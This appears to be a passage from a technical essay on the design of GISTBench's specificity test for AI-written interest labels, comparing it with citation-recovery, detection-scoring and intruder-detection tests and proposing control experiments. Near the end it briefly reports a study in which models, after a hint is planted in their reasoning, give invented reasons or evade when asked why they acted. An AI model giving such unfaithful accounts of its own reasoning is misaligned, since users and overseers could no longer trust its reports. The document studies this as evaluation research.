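Guo and colleagues instead compared generated interests with lists that users had confirmed and completed. A specialised model with 3 billion parameters scored 39.7% on its first ten interests, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 36.3%. On the complete profiles, Gemini scored 70.5% and the specialised model 54.9%. These scores measure agreement with the users' lists, and how much broad labels lower them depends on what the judge accepts as a match.

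Specificity matters in CLEAR because the system uses the interest labels as search queries. A separate judge checked about 8,000 pairs, each consisting of a video and an interest a user added. The matching pairs accounted for 87.2% of the sampled views. Like the groundedness check, this one doesn't penalise broad labels. A distractor test would show whether the labels are narrow enough to find the particular videos a user wants.

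## Related tests in fact-checking and interpretability

Before GISTBench, researchers had built tests in which the tester hides a link and a judge has to recover it. In fact-checking, the link is a citation, while in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, it is the link between a particular part of the network and the texts that activate it. These tests differ from GISTBench in what the judge sees and how it can answer, and the differences reveal some weaknesses in GISTBench's design.

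### Citation masking and recovery

Automated fact-checkers often explain a verdict in a paragraph that cites numbered pieces of evidence. In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024) tested whether the citations are in the right places. They removed one citation mark and asked a reader to find every sentence that should have it.

In one example, the claim is that Facebook will donate a dollar each time someone shares a photograph of a sick boy. One piece of evidence is that Facebook makes no such donations, and another is that the post is part of a long-running scam. The explanation cites each in a different sentence. If the tester removes the mark for the scam evidence, the reader has to find the sentence about the scam.

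This reverses GISTBench's task, because the reader starts from a piece of evidence and looks for the part of the explanation that relies on it. The distractors are the other sentences in the explanation, so the tester doesn't need a source pool.

The reader also sees the claim, the verdict, all the evidence and the remaining citation marks. The prompt required a model to cite each piece of evidence only once and never cite two in the same sentence, so a reader could often rule out the sentences that already had a mark, which makes some answers easier to find.

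The team took 100 claims from PolitiHop, a collection of fact-checked political claims with their evidence. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote the explanations, using evidence that either people or the model itself had selected. Five crowd workers then looked for one missing citation per explanation.

The team used control questions to find careful workers. For some of these, the team had deleted the citing sentence, so workers had to choose an option stating that no sentence fits. GISTBench's judge doesn't have this option, which is why the false label "LeBron James interviews" could score 80% in the earlier example.

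With human readers, GPT-4 had the best F1 score, 0.74, using evidence it had selected itself. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored between 0.49 and 0.53. These models date from 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The results for different readers are still useful. The table gives F1 for explanations based on evidence that people selected:

| Reader | GPT-4's explanations | GPT-3.5's explanations | Llama 2's explanations |
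|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

All of the readers ranked the three explaining models in the same order, but they gave very different scores. GPT-4's explanations scored from 0.57 to 0.83 depending on the reader, a wider range than the gap between any single reader's scores for the best and worst explanations. A score from this kind of test therefore means little unless the tester also reports which reader gave it.

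Some of the disagreement comes from letting readers pick any number of sentences. When reading its own explanations, GPT-4 found 96% of the sentences with a missing mark, but only 59% of its picks were correct. GPT-3.5 found 88%, and 82% of its picks were correct. Xing and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 overestimates the quality of citations, because its scores are higher than people's. Its scores could also be higher because it was better at the task than the crowd workers.

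The team also tried entailment models, which are trained to predict whether one text implies another. Their judgements agreed with people's much less than the language models' did. A language model processes the whole explanation, but an entailment model compares the evidence with one sentence at a time, so it lacks the context to identify what "such posts" refers to in a sentence about a scam.

It is less clear whether models cite better when people select the evidence. GPT-4 scored lower with human-selected evidence than with its own selections when people were the readers (0.63 against 0.74), but higher when GPT-4 was the reader (0.69 against 0.62). The team favoured human-selected evidence, mainly because of a larger experiment in which language models tested every citation. However, GPT-4 selected about five pieces of evidence per claim, while people selected about three. The explanations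 based on GPT-4's selections were therefore longer and gave readers more wrong sentences to choose from, which F1 doesn't correct for.

When a reader fails to recover a citation, the model may have put it in the wrong place, it may have fit another sentence equally well, or the reader may have made a mistake. Recovering the citation also doesn't show that the explanation is true or helpful. With human-selected evidence, people rated GPT-3.5's explanations more helpful than GPT-4's (72 against 67 out of 100), even though GPT-3.5's citations were harder to recover.

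*ATTRICITE* (2026) uses citation recovery to test a model's ability to search. The model reads a scientific passage with one citation removed and searches an index of academic papers for the one that the author cited. The test treats the author's citation as the correct answer, so a miss counts against the model, whereas in Xing and colleagues' test a miss counts against the explanation. Each test has to assume that the part it isn't scoring is reliable, just as GISTBench assumes that its judge is.

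### Detection scoring

Interpretability researchers use a similar test on descriptions of a network's inner workings. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild those lists from a large set of units, using only a few at a time. Each unit is called a **feature**, and it **activates** on a text when its value there is above zero.

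One autoencoder feature activates on phrases like "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". A language model described it as responding to words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to check their descriptions by hand.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) introduced **detection scoring** to automate the check. A model reads 40 short texts that activate a feature and writes a description. A judge then reads the description with five texts at a time and marks each text 1 if it fits or 0 if it doesn't. In the main experiments, each feature had 100 activating texts and 100 non-activating ones, so guessing would get about half of them right.

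An earlier method, which asked the judge to predict how strongly the feature activates on every token, took at least six times as many input tokens as detection scoring for the same number of texts.

Unlike in GISTBench, a model can't lower its score by citing the wrong items, because the answer key comes from measuring the network. The judge can also mark any number of texts, including none, so the test penalises descriptions that are too narrow or too broad.

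Both kinds of mistake occurred in the experiments. One feature activated on words like "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". A description that mentioned only buffers scored 74%, while one that covered the other words scored 93%. Another feature activated on texts about food, often leftovers. A description that mentioned food scored 89%, but a vague one about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity scored 54%.

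GISTBench penalizes narrow labels less. A model chooses which videos to cite, so it can write "LeBron James highlights", cite only LeBron clips and score well, even if the user watches every team in the league. GISTBench relies on its groundedness check to catch that kind of omission, but the check measures how many categories of interest a model finds, not how well a label covers its category.

False negatives are a problem here too. One example in the judge's prompt uses the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The correct answers include a text about a tackle and a guard but exclude one about a defensive end. All three are football positions, so a reader could reasonably disagree.

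The typical description scored 74%, compared with 51% for descriptions assigned at random. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings of 81 descriptions, so they are a useful but rough guide to how people would rate a description.

As with GISTBench, the random distractors are too easy. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features activate on less than 0.1% of the data, so randomly chosen texts rarely resemble the activating ones. If a feature responds to a word only in certain contexts, random texts are unlikely to include that word in other contexts, so a description that leaves out the context can still score well.

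The equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts make this worse. Suppose a feature activates on one text in 1,000, and its description fits all of those texts plus 1% of the others. In a test with 100 texts of each kind, a judge who applied the description perfectly would make about one mistake and score 99.5%. But among ordinary texts that fit the description, only about one in 11 would activate the feature.

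Researchers have started to use harder distractors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) tests each description on up to 50 activating texts, 50 random non-activating texts, and up to 50 more on which a similar feature activates instead. It reports separate scores for the random and harder texts, so readers can see how much of a description's success depends on easy distractors. Two models from different families judge each other's descriptions, which avoids a complication in GISTBench's results, where the judge and the tested model are related.

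Another way to check whether a description is too broad is to ask a model to write new texts from it and see whether they activate the feature. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, used both this test and detection on descriptions that a language model wrote of its own features. The method that did best on detection produced descriptions with an F1 score of 0.722, the same as the existing labels. But 44.6% of the texts written from the new descriptions activated the feature, compared with 36.6% for the existing labels.

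Part of that gap arose because the new method had six different descriptions per feature and the existing labels had only one. With five paraphrases added, the existing labels reached 41.1%. Still, the descriptions that did best on the writing test, at 47.6%, scored only 0.677 on detection. Pepper and colleagues explain that a broad description can help a judge recognise many activating texts but be a poor guide for writing new ones. For example, a model asked to write about "American football" would often produce texts that don't mention a tight end.

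### Intruder detection

A low detection score can mean that the description is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning to describe. **Intruder detection** separates these possibilities by leaving out the description. The judge sees a few items that supposedly belong together, plus one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out.

The idea comes from *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009), which tested topic models, programs that sort the words in a collection of documents into topics. In its **word intrusion** task, people looked for one intruder mixed in with a topic's five most probable words. Most people can easily pick out "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". The intruder had to be improbable in the tested topic but probable in another, so that people couldn't spot it just because it was rare.

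When people failed to pick the intruder, the topic itself was often muddled. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight people who saw them chose "taxis" instead of the actual intruder. Chang and colleagues also found that models that better predicted unseen documents often had less coherent topics.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the intruder task to SAE features. Each question has four texts that activate the feature, with the activating words highlighted, and one intruder that activates other features instead, with random words highlighted. Chance accuracy is 20%.

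The researchers did the task themselves on 56 features from a small language model and got 65% right on average, and 78% on the texts that activated the features most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. This suggests that people can tell without a written description what most of these features respond to.

Claude Sonnet 3.5, the language model in the main comparison, ranked the features much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Both sets of scores are noisy. People answered only 10 to 20 questions for most features, so a score of 65% on one feature has a standard error of 11 to 15 percentage points. The scores from the smallest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, matched people's least well. It got only 27% right, barely above chance, so a small judge can make clear features look meaningless.

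The correlation between people's intruder scores and detection scores for the same features was only 0.50. Some disagreement is expected, since a clear feature can have a bad description. Paulo and Belrose see this as a reason to measure the feature directly.

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied the test to a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Each item is a stretch of 33 amino acids in which the ones that activate the feature are highlighted. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 5,640 questions about 141 features, with 24 to 54 questions per feature and a median of 42.

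The researchers counted a feature as interpretable if the judge got at least half of its questions right, and 17 features passed. If they had only required a score significantly above the 20% chance level, 61 would have passed. A feature is very unlikely to pass the stricter threshold by chance, even with 24 questions, but the reported count depends heavily on the threshold.

Most of the judge's success came from a simple cue, which was the identity of the highlighted amino acids. A rule that compared only those amino acids and used no biological knowledge got 36.3% of the questions right, slightly more than the judge's 34.3%. The rule also passed 16 of the 17 features that the judge passed. On the 150 questions where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid was the same as in the other items, the judge got only 15.3% right, no better than guessing.

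So a feature could pass because it responds to one amino acid, even if its more interesting property is where in the protein that amino acid occurs. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with matching amino acids to test whether a judge understands the context. These would be hard distractors, like the basketball videos that a label can exclude only by specifying LeBron James.

The way the tester presents the items can also reveal the intruder. The researchers copied the positions of the intruder's highlights from a real activating item. A rule based only on those positions got 20.4% right, whereas it could have got 80.4% right if they had placed the highlights at random. Paulo and Belrose used random highlights, although these may be a weaker clue in ordinary text. GISTBench could have a similar problem if the descriptions of cited videos and distractors differed in length or style,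 but it draws both from the same dataset.

The length limit on a judge's answer can also affect its score. On features known to respond to a single amino acid, the protein judge scored 17% with a 16-token limit and 97% with a 512-token limit, because the shorter limit cut off its reasoning before it gave an answer. GISTBench's judge returns a short list of names, so it probably avoids this failure, though it might still do better if it could write out its reasoning first.

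### Finding the evidence without the explanation

Intruder detection works because people and language models can sort items by similarity without an explanation. GISTBench's judge could use the same shortcut to find the LeBron clips when given only the label "entertainment".

In the earlier pool with six sports distractors, an idealised judge given the label "sports" scored 40%, because it had to guess among ten sports videos. If the judge instead picked the four sports videos that are most alike, it would score 80% on average, because five of the ten are LeBron highlights and four of those five are cited. The label "LeBron James highlights" also scores 80% in that pool, so the test would not penalise the vague label. If the overlap filter removed only the uncited LeBron reel, both labels would score 100%.

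The judge still needs the label in this example, because a random pool might also contain four similar cooking videos, and without the label the judge couldn't tell which group the model had cited. But the label only has to distinguish between the groups, and "sports" would often be enough for that.

The evidence from intruder detection is indirect, because finding one odd text among five is easier than finding four related videos among 50. In detection scoring, the judge also sees several related texts at once, yet descriptions assigned at random scored only about 51%. This suggests judges don't just group similar items when the description is plainly wrong, though they might still do so when it is vague but correct.

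A tester could largely prevent this by putting only one cited video in each pool, as self-retrieval tests do with images. The judge would then have no group to find and would have to rely on the label. A label with five cited videos would need five pools, so GISTBench's retrieval step would take up to five times as much compute. The control without labels would take less compute, but it would only measure the problem, not prevent it.

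The table compares the four tests. The details for GISTBench follow Fostiropoulos and colleagues.

| | GISTBench's specificity test | Citation masking and recovery | Detection scoring | Intruder detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | Which videos the model cited for a label | Which sentences cited a piece of evidence | Which texts activate a feature | Which text doesn't activate the feature |
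| What the judge sees | The label, 50 descriptions and the number to find | The evidence and an explanation with one citation removed | A description of the feature and five texts at a time | Five texts with words highlighted, but no description |
| Distractors | Random videos from other users, after filtering | Other sentences in the same explanation | Usually random texts, sometimes ones that activate a similar feature | The four activating texts, since the intruder is the target |
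| What the judge can answer | Exactly as many videos as were cited | Any number of sentences, or none | Any number of texts, or none | Exactly one text |
| Chance level | 2% to 10% | Varies with the number of sentences | 50% with equal numbers of each kind | 20% |
| What a failure can mean, apart from a judge's mistake | A vague label, loose citations or similar distractors | A misplaced citation, or another sentence that fits | A description that is too broad, too narrow or wrong | A feature with no clear pattern, or an intruder that happens to fit |

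## What a high or low score shows

A label that scores 80% seems to be specific. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The judge used the label to find the cited videos.
2. The distractors represent the alternatives that the label ought to rule out.
3. A label that lets a judge pick out the cited videos is a specific label.

Any of the three can be false while the score stays high, so each one needs its own control.

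### Whether the judge used the explanation

As intruder detection suggests, a judge may be able to find the cited videos partly by their similarity to each other. The low scores of poor labels, such as Qwen2-7B's, are little evidence against this. A weak model may also cite videos that don't belong together, and its poor labels might score higher if the cited videos were similar.

The direct way to check whether the score depends on the label is to remove or replace the label. In a blank control, the judge sees the same 50 descriptions and the same number, but is told only that one unnamed interest led to that many of the videos. In a swapped control, the judge gets a label that the model wrote for another user. Fostiropoulos and colleagues don't report either control.

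The pool with the four LeBron James clips and another user's LeBron reel shows that the two controls measure different things. Suppose the distractors also include five similar videos about carbonara, and the judge looks for the group of videos that are most alike. Without a label, it picks the LeBron group half the time and the carbonara group the other half, so it scores 40% on average. With the label "LeBron James highlights", it scores 80%. The label therefore adds 40 points to the 40 the judge scores from the pool alone.

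A swapped label of "Italian Cooking Recipes" would score 0%, because the judge would pick the carbonara videos. That score shows that the judge follows labels, but not how well it would do without one. A swapped label of "soap making" matches nothing in the pool, so the judge might fall back on grouping and score 40% again. A tester who reports only an average over swapped labels would mix these two cases.

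The clearest evidence that such controls matter comes from interpretability. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing, a test related to detection scoring in which a judge sees a text with some tokens marked and says whether they match the description of a feature. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts such descriptions, stores the results of many of these tests.

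In texts that activate the feature, the software marks the tokens with strong activations, 1.9 per text on average for the features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In the other texts, it marks a fixed number of randomly chosen tokens, 3.6 on average. A rule that ignores the description and answers "no" whenever a text has exactly that fixed number of marks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of text) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that used the description. On 500 other features, a rule that wasn't given the number also scored higher than the language models, 0.902 to 0.844, but the result was inconclusive on a small set of features from another model.

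If a rule that ignores the description can score 0.97, then a score of 0.84 isn't by itself evidence that the description is any good. This doesn't mean that the language models were counting marks. When Chen removed the cue, the Llama judge's score hardly changed. Chen also found no proof that published rankings were wrong.

Under Chen's proposed standard, the score with the real explanation must beat the score of every rule that ignores the explanation, and the score with a shuffled explanation must not. On texts without the cues, Jev, a commercial decision model, predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.331 with the real explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one. The 0.331 is modest, but nearly all of it depends on the real explanation.

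For GISTBench, an obvious baseline to beat is a program that embeds the 50 descriptions and picks the n that are most alike, without using a judge. The blank and swapped controls would each take about as much compute as rerunning the retrieval step.

Other work already uses baselines without an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports a judge's scores with and without different kinds of explanation from a Llama model. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, explanations that only listed important tokens lowered the F1 score by 0.7 points, while those that presented whole sentences raised it by 4.1. Without the baseline, readers might have thought the token lists helped the judge.

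A label that passes these controls may still be vague, because "sports" can be enough to point a judge to the right group. To test whether a label's details matter, the tester needs to replace it with a more similar label, such as "Stephen Curry highlights" for "LeBron James highlights". If the judge still picks the LeBron clips because nothing else in the pool is closer, then "LeBron James" added nothing to the score, even if it is accurate.

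### Whether these distractors are the alternatives that matter

A test can be too easy even when the judge uses the label properly. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) worked out how to detect this for descriptions of neurons, the individual units of a neural network. They start with a neuron that activates only on pets and show it six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It activates on the first three.

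In the table, recall is the share of activating images that fit the explanation, and precision is the share of images fitting the explanation that activate the neuron. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of images that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. The last column applies GISTBench's rule to the same images. The judge must pick exactly three, and it guesses when the explanation doesn't determine which three.

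| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | Pick exactly three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| "Cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| "Pet" (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correct answer, "pet", ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" on precision, but only "pet" has a perfect IoU. GISTBench's rule also seems to do well here, but the scores for "dog" and "cat" depend on the judge guessing at random. A real judge that had to name a third image for "dog" would probably choose the cat over the flamingo, which would give "dog" a perfect score of 1.

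Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests of a metric. Both start from the correct explanation for a neuron and a list of the inputs that it fits:

- **Missing-labels test:** remove a random half of the inputs from the list, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow.
- **Extra-labels test:** add random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates an explanation that is too broad.

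A good metric should give a lower score after either change. The team counted a metric as passing if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in experiments with vision and language models and in simulations with ideal neurons. Of the 18 metrics they tested, five passed: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both tests but can become unreliable when a constant is added to a neuron's activations.

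The correlation result is the most relevant here because the team tested it on both the full dataset and a "top-and-random" sample of 25 inputs with very high activations and 25 random ones. Researchers often use this second kind of sample to save money.

| Share of neurons for which the score fell | Full data | Top-and-random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Missing-labels test | 99.41% | 87.83% |
| Extra-labels test | 99.92% | 60.26% |

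Both columns use the same metric, so the change from a pass to a failure comes only from the sample. When a concept is rare, 25 random inputs seldom include any that only the broader explanation fits, which is also why detection scoring is too easy. In the team's simulation with a concept that fits one input in 1,000, doubling the concept's size lowered the correlation by 0.147 on the full data but by only 0.0002 on the top-and-random sample.

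A GISTBench pool is also a top-and-random sample, with up to five cited videos as the top and 45 or more random videos from other users. The formula from the section on scoring shows what happens when a label with five citations becomes twice as broad:

| Share of distractors that fit the label | Score before | Score after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, doubled to 0.2% | 99.3% | 98.5% | Less than 1 point |
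| 1%, doubled to 2% | 93% | 87% | 6 points |
| 5%, doubled to 10% | 72% | 55% | 17 points |

GISTBench would therefore detect the extra breadth in a label about a popular topic but not in a label about a rare one. The overlap filter probably makes the drops even smaller.

The comparison has limits, some of which favour GISTBench. Real labels usually broaden by more than a factor of two; "basketball", for example, may fit ten times as many videos as "LeBron James highlights". When Oikarinen and colleagues used real broader categories of images instead of random additions, the top-and-random correlation still failed, but less severely: it fell for 70% of neurons, up from 47% with random additions on the same model.

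A more basic difference is that a neuron's description can be checked against its activation on any input, while a label for a user's interest has no equivalent check. If the description fits an image that leaves the neuron inactive, it is wrong about that image. But "NBA Basketball Highlights" can fit a stranger's video without being wrong, because a label has to fit more than the four cited clips to be useful for recommending videos this user has never seen.

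Oikarinen and colleagues note that a tester can keep a top-and-random sample if the calculation corrects for how the sample was drawn. Suppose a label fits all five cited videos and one of 45 distractors. In the mixed pool, five of the six videos that fit are cited. If the source pool has 1,000 videos, about 22 others would fit, so the cited ones would be only five of about 27. For a neuron, this corrected figure would be a fairer estimate of precision. For an interest label, it only measures how popular the topic is, and the tester still has to decide how broad is too broad.

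The missing-labels problem applies more fully here. If the model cites two of LeBron's dunks and two of his passes but writes "LeBron James dunks", the label leaves out half the evidence. It would probably still score 100% in a random pool, for the same reason that the false label "LeBron James interviews" can pass. So random distractors and a fixed number of picks do little to discourage labels that are too narrow.

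To run both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests on GISTBench, a tester could take a few hundred labels and write two altered versions of each, one that covers about half of the evidence and one that is moderately broader than the original. If the scores barely change, the distractor pool doesn't contain the alternatives that matter.

### Whether telling items apart is the same as being specific

Even against well-chosen distractors, a text can identify the evidence without describing what the evidence has in common.

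The four cited clips in GISTBench's example are titled "LeBron's game-winning dunk vs Celtics", "Top 10 plays of the week", "Conference finals recap" and "Buzzer beater compilation 2024". The label "Celtics plays finals compilation" takes one word from each title. It has four words, as the prompt allows. A judge could easily find all four clips by matching words, but the label doesn't describe an interest anyone has.

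Good labels can also share words with their evidence. "NBA" appears in the hashtags of the clips because the clips are about the NBA, so a rule against shared words would penalize the best label available. The tester can instead paraphrase a label to see whether it still works without the shared words. A judge given "Professional basketball highlights" should identify the clips about as well as with the original label, but probably wouldn't if given "Boston moves championship collection". Paraphrasing works less well for names, since a paraphrase of "LeBron James" tests whether the judge knows who he is.

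Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied a closely related problem in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They measured how well an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer to a question. An explanation can help by informing the observer or by giving the answer away. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The explanation is that they are "likely to be exhausted", and one of the choices is "exhaustion".

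Their metric, LAS, handles this in three steps:

1. For each question, check whether the observer predicts the model's answer correctly from the question and explanation together (1 or 0), and subtract the result from the question alone (1 or 0).
2. Check whether the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. If so, the explanation leaks.
3. Average the differences separately for leaking and nonleaking explanations, then take the mean of the two averages: LAS = ½(LAS₀ + LAS₁).

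The subtraction works like a blank control. The grouping stops a large number of leaking explanations from dominating the result. Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault in itself. They estimate that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another.

A version for interest labels could use a simple program that ranks videos by the words they share with the label. A label counts as leaking if the program finds the cited videos. Suppose 80 of 100 labels leak and beat the blank control by 60 points on average, while the other 20 beat it by 20 points. The plain average is 52 points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is 40. The gap between the groups would suggest that word matching accounts for much of the success, though labels that share words with their evidence may also be better labels.

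*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) cautions that frequent leakage can override the effect of the averaging. With a leakage rate of 97%, half of the final score would depend on the 3% of explanations that don't leak. GISTBench's descriptions consist largely of hashtags, so its labels may well leak often. A paraphrase avoids this problem because it tests each label against itself.

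A list can also identify evidence without describing it. The text "a dunk against the Celtics, a top ten, a finals recap and some buzzer beaters" would let a judge find the clips in almost any pool, even if the list were paraphrased. GISTBench's five-word limit largely prevents this, but a test of longer explanations would lack that protection.

Testing an explanation on held-out items helps show whether it merely lists the items it was based on. The model writes its explanation from some of the items, and the judge then uses it to look for others that the model didn't see. "NBA Basketball Highlights" would help the judge find a new reel of dunks, but a list of the original items wouldn't necessarily help with a clip of three-pointers. Interpretability researchers often work this way. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend evaluating an explanation on data separate from the data used to write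 it.

GISTBench could do something similar with data it already has, because the model reads a long history in separate batches. A tester could pair a label from one batch with the videos that the model cited for the same category in another. But the two batches may have produced labels for different interests, such as "LeBron James" and "NBA Draft Picks". The tester would first have to check that the new videos are relevant to the label, or a good label would fail because its interest didn't appear in the second batch.

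A label that joins two topics with "or" is the hardest case, because it passes both controls. Suppose a model cites two NBA clips and two carbonara videos for "NBA highlights or carbonara recipes". A judge could use the label to find all four, and would do equally well with a paraphrase of the label or with new videos on either topic.

| Explanation | Original test | After a paraphrase | With held-out evidence |
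|---|---|---|---|
| "NBA Basketball Highlights" | High | High | High |
| "Celtics plays finals compilation" | High | Low | Low |
| A list of the four clips | High | High | Low |
| "NBA highlights or carbonara recipes" | High | High | High |

The formula confirms that joining two topics in one label barely lowers the score. If each topic has two cited videos and its label fits 2% of the distractors, the separate labels score 74% each. The combined label has four cited videos and fits 4% of the distractors, so it scores 72%.

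A description that joins two unrelated things isn't necessarily a mistake. Some neurons respond to both, and Oikarinen and colleagues point out that "water OR river" could be a correct description. For such a neuron, the joined description is better than either half. A user can also like both basketball and carbonara, but a label is supposed to name one interest, and a joined label hides that there are two. The tester can detect this by testing each half separately. If "NBA highlights" matches only half of the cited videos and "carbonara recipes" matches the rest, the label should be split.

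### What no score establishes

An explanation that passes every one of these controls is specific to its evidence. It may still be false, incomplete, useless or unfaithful.

A high specificity score doesn't show that an explanation is true, because the judge's input doesn't include how the user reacted to the videos. If the user had skipped all four LeBron clips, the judge would give the same answer, and only the groundedness check would detect the error.

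A high score doesn't require a real person's viewing history. If a tester assembled a history from randomly chosen videos, a model would probably still find some basketball clips in it and label them precisely. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the equivalent experiment for interpretability in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, setting parts of the autoencoder to random values instead of learning them. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained autoencoders on language models whose own weights were random. The features of these autoencoders could also get scores close to those from a trained model. The descriptions may be accurate about which texts activate a feature, but a high score doesn't prove that the language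 model learned anything.

Specificity does not measure completeness. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest specificity of the open-weight models on the synthetic data, but its groundedness recall was 43.9%, so it missed more than half of the interest categories that could be found. On KuaiRec, its recall was 29.5%.

Even these recall figures may be too high, because the benchmark counts only categories that at least one tested model found. Fostiropoulos and colleagues compared seven of the models and reported that 41.4% of the categories were each found by only one model, and just 1.3% by all seven, so an eighth model would probably have added more. A specificity score can't reflect missed categories, because an interest that the model never names has no mixed pool.

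**Usefulness.** GISTBench doesn't test whether its labels improve recommendations, which Fostiropoulos and colleagues describe as a separate problem. A label like "2024 conference finals recap" might single out one video perfectly but leave a recommender with almost nothing else to suggest.

The best evidence on this gap comes from steering, where researchers amplify one feature of a language model to push its writing towards a concept such as cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models. They scored each autoencoder on interpretability, using detection scoring of its feature descriptions, and on steering, based on how well its features controlled the model's output.

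The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the autoencoders' interpretability scores and their steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that in a randomly chosen pair of the autoencoders, the one with the higher interpretability score is also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for autoencoders that use few features at a time, and disappeared for those that use many.

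The team then selected the features that changed the model's predictions most. This improved steering a lot, but the size of the improvement had almost no relationship with interpretability (−0.069, with an interval that includes zero). They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the best steering features. The figure supports a weaker claim, because it is based on each autoencoder's percentage gain over its own earlier score, and an autoencoder that steered badly at first has more room to improve. It doesn't show that features with clear descriptions steer worse. The study does establish that a good interpretability score is a weak guide to whether a feature will be useful for control.

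A specific explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it has nothing to do with what caused the output. To test this, researchers need to know the cause, and the surest way is to introduce it themselves. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a hint into a model's private reasoning, which leads the model to leave an expected item out of a list. The model then has to explain why it left the item out, and a judge classifies its answer as disclosing the hint, giving an invented reason, or evading the question.

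An invented reason could be very specific. For example, a tester could add the sentence "this user is a basketball fan" to the prompt before the viewing history. The label "NBA Basketball Highlights" would get the same specificity score whether it came from that sentence or from the videos. To find the cause, the tester would have to remove the sentence and see whether the label changes, which tests the explaining model rather than the judge.

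### Finding the cause of a low score

A low score is also ambiguous. The label may be vague, which is a fault in the explanation. Otherwise, the model may have cited the wrong videos, the distractors may include false negatives, or the judge may be weak, and none of these is a fault in the explanation.

Combining two of the earlier controls, a careful human-written label and a person in the judge's place, separates most of these causes. The model judge and the person each try both labels, which gives four scores for each pool:

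| Cause of the low score | Original label, model judge | Careful label, model judge | Original label, person | Careful label, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague label | Low | High | Low | High |
| Weak judge | Low | Low | High | High |
| False negatives | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Wrong citations | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The last two rows look the same, but you can distinguish them by the person's mistakes. With false negatives, the person wrongly picks videos that closely resemble the cited ones, such as another user's LeBron reel. When the citations are wrong, the person misses cited videos that don't fit the careful label, such as the knife-skills tutorial cited for "Italian Cooking Recipes". GISTBench's annotators found a subtler case, in which a model had cited content about self-driving cars for "Electric Vehicle Technology".

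The careful label must describe the main topic without trying to cover every stray citation. If the tester wrote "cooking" to include the knife-skills tutorial, the label would be vague and the cause harder to see. One person should write the label and another should search the pool, since the writer already knows which videos are cited.

Real pools often have more than one problem. A score might rise from 40% to 60% with a careful label, and to 80% when a person also replaces the judge. The label and the judge would then each account for about 20 points of the shortfall, and the remaining 20 would come from the citations or the distractors. The order of the substitutions can change these shares, which is a reason to collect all four scores instead of stopping at the first improvement.

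A check that takes less work can detect a judge that is insensitive to vague text. The tester replaces some high-scoring labels with generic ones and sees whether the score falls. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) did this with a judge that accepts or rejects explanations by their usefulness, and the judge accepted fewer explanations after the replacement. But that judge had been told to reject generic text, so its task was easier than GISTBench's, where vagueness shows up only as a wrong choice among 50 videos.

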